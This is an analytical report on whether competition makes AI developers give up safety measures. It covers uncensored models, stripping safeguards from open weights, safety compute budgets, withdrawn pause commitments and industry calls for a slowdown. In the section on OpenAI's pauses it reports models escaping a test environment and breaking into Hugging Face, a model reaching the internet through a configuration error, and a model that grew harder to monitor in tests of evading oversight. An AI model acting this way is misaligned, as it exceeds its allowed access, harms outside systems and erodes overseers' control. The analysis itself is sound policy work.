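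Venice.ai advertises uncensored models. 10a Labs found that it offered 144 models for text, images, video and sound, including ordinary ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presumably, even some of Venice's customers are willing to accept refusals to get a better model.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT should "treat adult users like adults" and allow erotica for people who had verified their age. OpenAI delayed the planned feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Critics feared that it would encourage unhealthy attachments and expose children to sexual material. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* notes that people had recently used Grok to make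 fake nude pictures of real people, including children.

OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In August 2026, the company introduced stricter rules for users under 18, including a ban on romantic language (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). A month later, ChatGPT still restricted erotica for adults, and the adult mode had no launch date, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

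Altman presumably expected many customers to want erotica, yet OpenAI went without it while a rival offered something similar. This is modest evidence against the forecast. The evidence would be stronger if the restriction had clearly left OpenAI worse off, but a scandal involving children could easily have cost the company more than erotica would have earned.

Users had more influence over Replika, an AI companion app. *Me and My Bot* (2026) reports that many users felt a real loss when the developer removed erotic roleplay, and that the company reversed the decision. A company whose customers come for intimacy has much less freedom to restrict it than one that sells a general assistant.

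### What users want from unrestricted models

Fiction seems to be a large part of the demand. Aubakirova and colleagues classified about 52% of open-weight use on OpenRouter as roleplay, a category that includes adult content. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined requests for AI-written fiction. About half were for fan fiction, and over a quarter were sexually explicit. The researchers thought both figures were probably too low.

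Sex may be less important than companionship or romance to people who use AI companions. *Me and My Bot* reports that in Reddit communities for these users, fewer than 8% of the posts about relationships with chatbots were mainly about sexual roleplay. Companionship and romance each accounted for roughly six times as many. However, people may avoid discussing sex in public, and the researchers gave each post only one main topic.

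Some roleplay users want more restraint. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) describes people who complained about filters, but also people who were annoyed or distressed when a chatbot turned a story sexual without being asked.

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a website for sharing code, that used or recommended uncensored models. About 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and another 16% processed documents. An AI model classified a quarter of all the applications as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware, but nobody checked its accuracy, so that share is uncertain. The applications had about 11,600 stars in total, GitHub's form of bookmark, or seven each on average, which suggests that few were popular.

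Legitimate security work may require examining malicious code that an ordinary assistant would refuse to discuss. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that defenders can adapt open-weight models and run them on their own systems to find flaws and respond to attacks.

Other people mainly want fewer lectures. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) studied how users react to refusals and found that they reacted most negatively to flat refusals and least negatively to partial answers. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in people's judgments of what a model should do, while the user's intention explained almost none. Developers can therefore satisfy some of this demand by improving how their models refuse, and safe-completion training may help.

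Privacy doesn't require removing safeguards either. Someone who doesn't want to send medical records to an AI company can run an open-weight model at home with its safeguards intact.

### Why a low alignment tax doesn't bind users

Once a developer releases a model's weights, other people can remove its safeguards for a tiny fraction of the cost of training it, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The developer can't recall the weights or make anyone install a safer version. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, in the same way.

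The developer and the user face separate decisions:

the developer keeps the safeguards if T < B

the user removes them if V > R

Here *T* is the alignment tax, and *B* is what the safeguards are worth to the developer in customers, reputation and legal protection. *V* is what unrestricted answers are worth to the user, and *R* is the effort and money needed to remove the safeguards or find a copy with them already removed. Reducing *T* makes a model with safeguards more competitive, so the developer is more likely to keep them, but it doesn't affect the user's decision whether to use a model without them.

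Even a small minority who object to safeguards can matter. If 99.9% of a billion users were happy with safeguards, a million would not be. Most of that million might only want a racier story, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. The report is concerned about highly motivated people who intend harm. Society can't ignore even a few people trying to build weapons, although a company can ignore the loss of a few customers.

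This problem affects refusals much more than alignment in Christiano's narrow sense. A fraudster wants a model that follows instructions faithfully, so has no reason to remove that part of its training.

Developers can make safeguards harder to remove by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This raises *R* because the user then has to supply knowledge the model never learned. Size also makes removal harder. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise to run and alter that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. That would limit misuse by amateurs much more than misuse by criminal organisations or governments.

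Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues warn that further training can do this even when the data is harmless and commonly used. A hospital that trains a model further on its own paperwork may therefore make it less safe, and would have to test it again to find out.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

One reply is that the most dangerous abilities appear first in closed models, where developers can still enforce safeguards. Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the earliest closed model that matches a new open-weight model and comparing their release dates.

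*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking abilities of open-weight and frontier models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

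Others have measured more general ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. A researcher's web page, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a similar index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, compares results on nine public benchmarks with results on eight private ones.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gap in months |
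|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis index, mid-2026 | 2 to 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

The private benchmarks may give the more realistic figure, because developers can train their models on questions similar to public ones. The trend is also unclear. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index has shrunk a lot from nearly ten months in December 2024, but Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap has risen from three months to four. AISI added that its results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

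A gap of several months is useful if people act during it. Software companies can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws in their products before anyone has an equally good model without safeguards. This is why AISI describes the gap as preparation time. Four months is much less helpful against a biological weapon, because developing and distributing a new vaccine usually takes longer.

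The gap also delays a given danger without removing it. If closed models become good enough in January to help an amateur cause a serious outbreak, a four-month gap means the amateur can get the same help without safeguards in May. The amateur doesn't need the improvements closed models have made since January, and may not have to pay more either. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far.

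## How much money, staff and time do frontier developers give to safety?

Frontier developers seem to give safety a small share of their resources, but what they choose to spend may be very different from what alignment would cost. Suppose the accounts of two companies both show 2% of the budget going to safety. At one company, that is enough to make systems that reliably do what people want. The other would need to spend 30% to achieve this, but stops at 2% because its customers don't notice the difference.

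Christiano's test concerns the resources that successful alignment uses. If a system is well aligned, its developer needed no more resources than it used. If the system isn't well aligned, we know only that this amount, used in this way, was too little. One way to tell whether a problem needs few resources or is neglected is to ask whether the people working on it got the resources they wanted.

### The 20% pledge

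In July 2023, OpenAI set up a superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Sources told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never got it. Quartz adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for graphics processors.

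The pledge was also smaller than it sounded because it covered only compute secured by mid-2023, which soon became a small part of the total. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at about threefold a year. If total compute grew as fast, 20% of the first year's compute would equal 6.7% of the second year's, 2.2% of the third's and 0.7% of the fourth's. One person also said OpenAI never made clear whether the team would get 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year.

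OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when both its leaders resigned, and folded the work into its other research (Goldman, 2024). A later New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share of compute at 1–2%, according to a summary on the news site daily.dev.

The refused requests suggest neglect, because the researchers had uses for more compute and OpenAI itself had judged that the problem deserved a fifth of its compute. Without that judgment, the refusals would be weaker evidence, since research teams nearly always want more chips.

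### Anthropic's 6%

The most useful recent figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Research led by AI systems used about 12% in the same week. Anthropic published the estimates in September, after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. It argued that compute is one of the easiest parts of AI research for outsiders to verify (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company said it planned to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

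Anthropic's 6% is far below the third of AI research budgets that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 for safety and ethical use (cited in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Because it covers a week of the whole company's research, it can't be compared directly with the 1.6% of pretraining compute that OpenAI used for a single training run, InstructGPT.

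Safety's share of compute probably understates the effort that goes into it. A researcher can spend a month designing a test for deception that runs in an afternoon, while one large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks. If safety work generally needs fewer chips per person, it could use 6% of the compute and a much larger share of the staff.

The figure also depends on what counts as safety. A company might use 6% of its research compute on work with no obvious commercial use, such as looking for hidden goals in a model, and another 15% on assistant training. It could defensibly report either 6% or 21%, because assistant training makes models safer as well as easier to sell. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They would count doubtful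 cases as capabilities work, partly because companies could otherwise relabel their capabilities work.

Safeguards that run while customers use a model complicate the count further, because they aren't research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of a company's compute report, in which the company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for research that doesn't advance capabilities, 4% for safeguard filters and most of the rest for customers. Safety research in this example is about 6% of all research, much like Anthropic's figure. Including the filters doubles safety's share of total compute from 4% to 8%.

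Christiano's test is about the trend, which one week is too short to show. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular reports, checked by outside auditors, as a first step towards slowing AI development. These reports would show whether the share rises or falls as companies grow, but not whether it is large enough.

### What 6% is worth

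Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. To turn 6% of research compute into money, one also has to know how much of that spending went to research. Anthropic's securities filing gives only a rough answer. As Gan reads it, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more covered research, model development, the company's own use of its models, and free users. Gan also cites an estimate that research and development took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. Using that share,

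$10 billion × 0.60 × 0.06 = $360 million

The result would be $300 million if research accounted for only half of the spending, and about $440 million if it accounted for the full 73%. All three figures assume that the week in July was typical of the quarter and that a unit of compute costs the same for every use.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $17.0 billion that quarter, so safety compute came to about 2% of revenue. At that rate, Anthropic would spend about $1.4 billion a year on safety compute, more than three times the $433 million that Epoch AI estimates it spent on all its compute and infrastructure in 2023. Safety spending can therefore grow a great deal while its share of revenue stays the same or falls.

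The price of the chips also leaves out the revenue they could have earned. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says demand has usually exceeded what it has, so chips used for safety research could have served customers. If paying customers still used 27% of compute in the third quarter, about $2.7 billion of compute brought in $17 billion, or roughly $6 for every dollar spent. At that rate, the chips used for safety could have earned more than $2 billion. The actual loss was probably well below this, because the next customers in line would pay less than the average, and because customers come for models that research has produced. But it could easily have been more than the chips' $360 million price.

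### Staff

Public information about safety staff mostly concerns people who left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by that August. Besides Leike and Sutskever, those who left included John Schulman, a co-founder who had led the team behind ChatGPT. When Leike left, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

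Departures are a poor measure of a company's remaining safety effort, since it can hire replacements. The people who left may also have continued working on safety elsewhere. Leike and Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic, a competitor. Simple models of a race leave out the risk that a company that neglects safety may lose researchers who are also valuable for its products. This risk gives developers a commercial reason to spend something on safety, though perhaps only enough to keep their staff.

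The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, surveys companies about their safety teams and about outside testing before release. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* includes the survey and grades companies in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing, but safety spending is not one of them. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

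If the graders are roughly right, low spending on safety doesn't mean that developers have solved the problem cheaply. Some of the practices in the survey also need hardly any compute. For example, 16 of its questions are about whistleblowing policies, and a company can write a good policy for the price of some lawyers' time, so expense probably doesn't explain a bad score on those questions.

### Testing time

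OpenAI gave testers six months to examine GPT-4. By April 2025, testers sometimes had less than a week to examine its latest models, according to a Financial Times report described in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One tester said OpenAI should now be more cautious. The report relied on eight people familiar with the testing, who also said it had become less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). When another reporter asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities.

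Shorter tests aren't necessarily worse. Automated tests can run thousands of questions on a model overnight, and a company that releases models more often may test each one for less time without reducing its total effort. Thirteen releases a year with two weeks of testing each take as many weeks as one release with 26. But some dangers are slow to find. To learn whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, testers may have to recruit volunteers and watch them work in a laboratory, which can't be done in a few days. The testers' complaints therefore matter more than the number of days, though nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the dropped work would have found anything.

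In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its unreleased Astra models and was slowing development overall. Tech Brew quotes Altman as saying that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". The slowdown followed a second quarter in which OpenAI lost $12.3 billion on revenue of about $6.7 billion.

Delaying a release can cost more than the safety research itself. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $185 million a day. If a new model would raise that by 10%, releasing it 30 days later means giving up about $550 million in revenue, which is more than the estimated cost of one quarter's safety compute. The actual loss could be much smaller, especially if customers have no better model to switch to in the meantime.

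### Costs that never appear as safety spending

In October 2026, Amodei listed things Anthropic had done in the previous year that he considered good for safety and very costly to the business. They included delaying its Mythos model, filtering biology questions very aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting a Californian AI safety law when regulation was unpopular. Figures for research compute don't include the cost of these actions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the cost was substantial, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to act as it did.

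Anthropic's filing for investors gives a different impression. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both accounts may be accurate but incomplete, since Anthropic has an incentive to emphasise its sacrifices to people worried about AI and to minimise them to people buying its shares. Outsiders should be cautious about both until someone puts numbers on the individual decisions.

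### Who should give up the compute?

To use more compute for safety, a developer would have to take it from customers or from capability research, which makes models more powerful. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled which choice would reduce the risk of catastrophe more for the same loss to customers.

The model covers an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. The developer starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. Catastrophe here means that people permanently lose control of AI, and accumulated safety knowledge makes this less likely from then on. The speed at which that knowledge grows depends on *s*, safety's share of compute:

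learning speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5%)

Doubling the share of compute given to safety from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Half of the learning comes from studying models the developer has already released, which needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns to compute.

Moving compute from customers to safety research reduces the services customers receive but does not delay capability progress. If the compute comes from capability research instead, progress slows by about three days for each percentage point moved. Safety researchers then have longer to learn before each new level of capability arrives, but people are also exposed to each dangerous level for longer. Customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that will become available when capability research finishes.

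The answer depends largely on that last delay. The table shows how much cumulative risk each source removes per unit of lost service, after the developer has raised its safety share to 14.8% by reducing service to customers.

| Where the extra safety compute comes from | Risk removed per unit of lost service |
|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the compute it releases | 0.062 |
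| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 0.111 |

Taking compute for extra safety from customers is as good as taking it from capability research if customers can eventually use 63.5% of all compute. Above that share, finishing early is valuable to customers, so the compute should come from them. Below it, some should come from capability research too.

The better source of compute for safety work also depends on how the developer divides its compute at the start. When capability research takes more than 64%, slowing it a little causes so little delay that it becomes the better source, however much compute customers can use later. Gan applies this rule to Anthropic's accounts. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026 went to things other than paying customers, so by this rule it should fund more safety work by slowing capability research. However, the 73% includes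 free users and internal use, so the true research share may be below 64%. The same calculation gave 62% for 2025, which favored the other source.

Gan also finds that a developer should spend a larger share on safety early than later. Gan compares two plans under which customers lose services worth about two months of what they would normally receive during the 18 months. Raising the safety share to 14.8% throughout lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Spending about 26% on safety until AI is 30% of the way to the end point, then returning to 5%, lowers it to 52%. Early spending is more effective because the safety knowledge it produces helps for the rest of the period, and customers lose less early on because the models are weaker and there is less compute to serve them with.

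The 75% starting risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and Gan treats it as a scenario, not an estimate. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the best early-spending plan lowers it to 14%, and the advice about who should pay doesn't change. That advice depends much more on how quickly the value that customers place on extra services diminishes. One alternative assumption lowers the 63.5% threshold to 43%, and another raises it above 100%, which means capability research should always contribute.

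The model's most important simplification for the competitiveness requirement is that it has only one developer. It represents rivals only through a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Taking compute from customers for safety therefore looks very competitive, because every new AI model still arrives on time. In a real market, customers whose share of compute fell from 45% to 35.2%, a loss of about a fifth, could move to a company that hadn't made the cut.

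The scenario starts with 5% of all compute going to safety, which is about 9% of the compute used for research and already more than Anthropic's 6%. Even nearly tripling that share leaves the chance of catastrophe above one half. If those judgments about risk are roughly correct, making such systems safe would take far more resources than any developer is known to devote to it. If safety research turns out to be much more productive than Gan assumes, 6% might be plenty.

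## Have developers dropped safety measures that put them at a disadvantage?

Developers have dropped promises to accept large disadvantages even if their competitors don't, but they have kept taking precautions that delay them by a few weeks or use some extra computation. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Six months later, OpenAI paused some of its own training for two weeks, although Anthropic saw no need to do the same.

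### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out levels of dangerous ability and the precautions each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level. The company retained this commitment when it revised the policy in October 2024.

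Anthropic withdrew the commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), citing "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Christiano had forecast something very similar in 2017, but now a developer was using the argument to explain its own decision. Anthropic added that no rival had yet forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up, but that it thought this likely enough to prepare for.

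The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for AI that could greatly speed up scientific research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system show that even attackers backed by leading governments couldn't steal it and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research on security, detailed logs of its development work and published reports on the risks, but it doesn't guarantee that it will meet the recommended standard.

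Anthropic also made three promises that depend on what its competitors do. The first two apply to models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
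| A competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table doesn't cover a close race against a careless rival, the situation Christiano's forecast is about. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case. If it goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must publish its comparison with rivals' risks. If that comparison plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps govern the company must approve.

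*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic author, defended the change. It noted that earlier versions of the policy had always allowed revisions and had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable itself. He also thought Anthropic had changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. A possible example came in May 2025, when the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop. Anthropic said the dangers at that level didn't warrant such protection.

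The defence is correct about the wording, but a promise that a company can withdraw still constrains the company somewhat, because withdrawing it is embarrassing. Anthropic accepted that embarrassment to avoid a possible future disadvantage. This is good evidence that the forecast holds for promises, but weaker evidence that it holds for precautions already in use, because Anthropic said it would maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

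Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In the October exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, he also said that Anthropic's example influences other companies much more if Anthropic is at the frontier. This gives even a developer that cares a great deal about safety a reason to avoid measures that put it at a disadvantage, since falling behind would reduce its influence as well as its sales. Outsiders have trouble telling this reasoning from ordinary commercial ambition, because either would lead a developer to try to stay in front.

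### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had updated its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

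Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and noted that the same update had made testing for political disinformation voluntary. The conditions are fairly strict as written, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leaders can approve or reject the internal safety group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee.

A clause like this could also let one careless company lower the standards of others. Suppose three developers have safeguards that experts would score at 9, 8 and 4 out of 10. If the first two may relax their requirements as long as they stay above the third, both could fall to 5 without breaking their policies. The requirement to check the overall risk is therefore important, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to verify.

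### Models kept from the public

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to delay six weeks earlier, and according to a footnote in the system card, its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model from general release.

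The restriction lasted nine weeks for ordinary customers, until Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it cost twice as much as the company's Opus models and, by Anthropic's own account, outscored OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models on every benchmark. Delaying a general release is much easier for a developer whose customers can't get an equally good model elsewhere.

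Anthropic also kept using Mythos internally. Its staff got an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. The public couldn't use a Mythos-class model until fifteen weeks later. Keeping a model from customers reduces sales, but it doesn't slow the company's research the way stopping training does.

OpenAI followed Anthropic in restricting access, partly because the government asked it to. It already gave only vetted users unrestricted access to its best hacking models. In June, the Trump administration asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A government source said this was what happened with models of that calibre. Anthropic had at first accepted this kind of restriction alone, and it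 became less of a disadvantage as OpenAI began to accept it too.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it secured its research systems and monitored more of its training. On 7 August, the company determined that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

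The framework committed OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). OpenAI halted only part of the work, delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run but continuing smaller ones under stricter controls. Even so, this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development for safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

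The large run restarted on 28 August, and four days later OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first suspected the rating.

Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause. On 14 August, it said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it kept to the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week that OpenAI released Astra. Although OpenAI had paused alone when Anthropic was claiming the best scores for a public model, it said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

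OpenAI's pause counts against the claim that developers always drop safety measures that put them at a disadvantage to rivals. But the pause was short, and OpenAI had its own reasons for it. A model that breaks into another company's systems is a legal and commercial danger to its developer. Several senior safety staff had also recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused. A fair test of the claim would need a precaution that puts the developer at a greater disadvantage and mainly protects other people.

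OpenAI's safety measures still required extra computation after the pause. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the company's new monitoring system needed about 20% as much computation as the model activity it monitored. If that activity accounted for half of a training run's computation, the whole run would need about 10% more. OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on its more capable models, whether or not other developers did the same.

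OpenAI was less willing to wait until Astra was easier to monitor. It acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It released the model anyway and said that improving monitoring remained a research priority. Containing the model had taken a few weeks of engineering, but nobody knew how long it would take to make its reasoning easier to follow, so waiting for that could have meant an open-ended delay.

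OpenAI stopped training again in September, after an internal research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October with further safeguards and no internet access for frontier training, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, the outside groups METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. The company had stopped training twice in one summer, but it restarted before its system was free of serious flaws.

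### Whether to release models, or train them at all

By November, people inside the companies were discussing much larger sacrifices. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*. According to the summary of the article in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026), many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable models. The debate covered keeping future models for internal use and whether to train them at all.

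A company that keeps its best model for internal use gives up sales but can still use the model to build the next one. Some of the danger remains, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, not while working for customers. Not training the model at all avoids that danger but lets a rival catch up.

Anthropic chose a limited version of the second option. Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns. Anthropic was one of the two leading developers, so it again had some room to wait. OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails, a much smaller step than delaying a model.

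The delay may also set Anthropic back less than it appears to. Anthropic has usually had more demand than computing power, so it could use some of the idle chips to serve customers or improve existing models. The disadvantage will grow if the delay extends past January to March or June and a rival releases something better. It is too early to say whether Anthropic would keep waiting in that case.

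Some people have argued that a developer should build a large lead so that it can pause later. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* mentions this as a possible unstated reason for Anthropic's decision to limit rivals' use of its models. The strategy also fits the company's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead. But the developer has to race to build that lead, and rivals who see its lead growing have more reason to hurry.

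### Calls for a shared pace

Anthropic had asked for help with this problem in June, when it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI researchers helped shape the letter. Altman wanted the government, not any one company, to control the tools and decide when to use them, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

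Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard example of a collective action problem. Christiano made nearly the same argument in 2017.

The main difference is that Christiano was asking for a competitive alignment method before developers needed one. By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A company without an adequate method has to slow down, which is a form of alignment tax that rivals can exploit immediately.

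Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September and that all four of the biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the call. However, endorsing a slowdown takes little effort, and none of them had committed to slowing down by a particular amount.

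Amodei was more specific in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. He wanted a law because a company that waited alone would be at a disadvantage. If its model could double the speed of its research, waiting 90 days would lose it 90 extra days' worth of work while a rival gained them. If every company waited, progress would be slower, but none would fall behind because it had waited.

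Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal on 30 November, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, raise the limits over time, and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two men wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

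Any such agreement needs a way to measure ability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average log probability of the correct next token)

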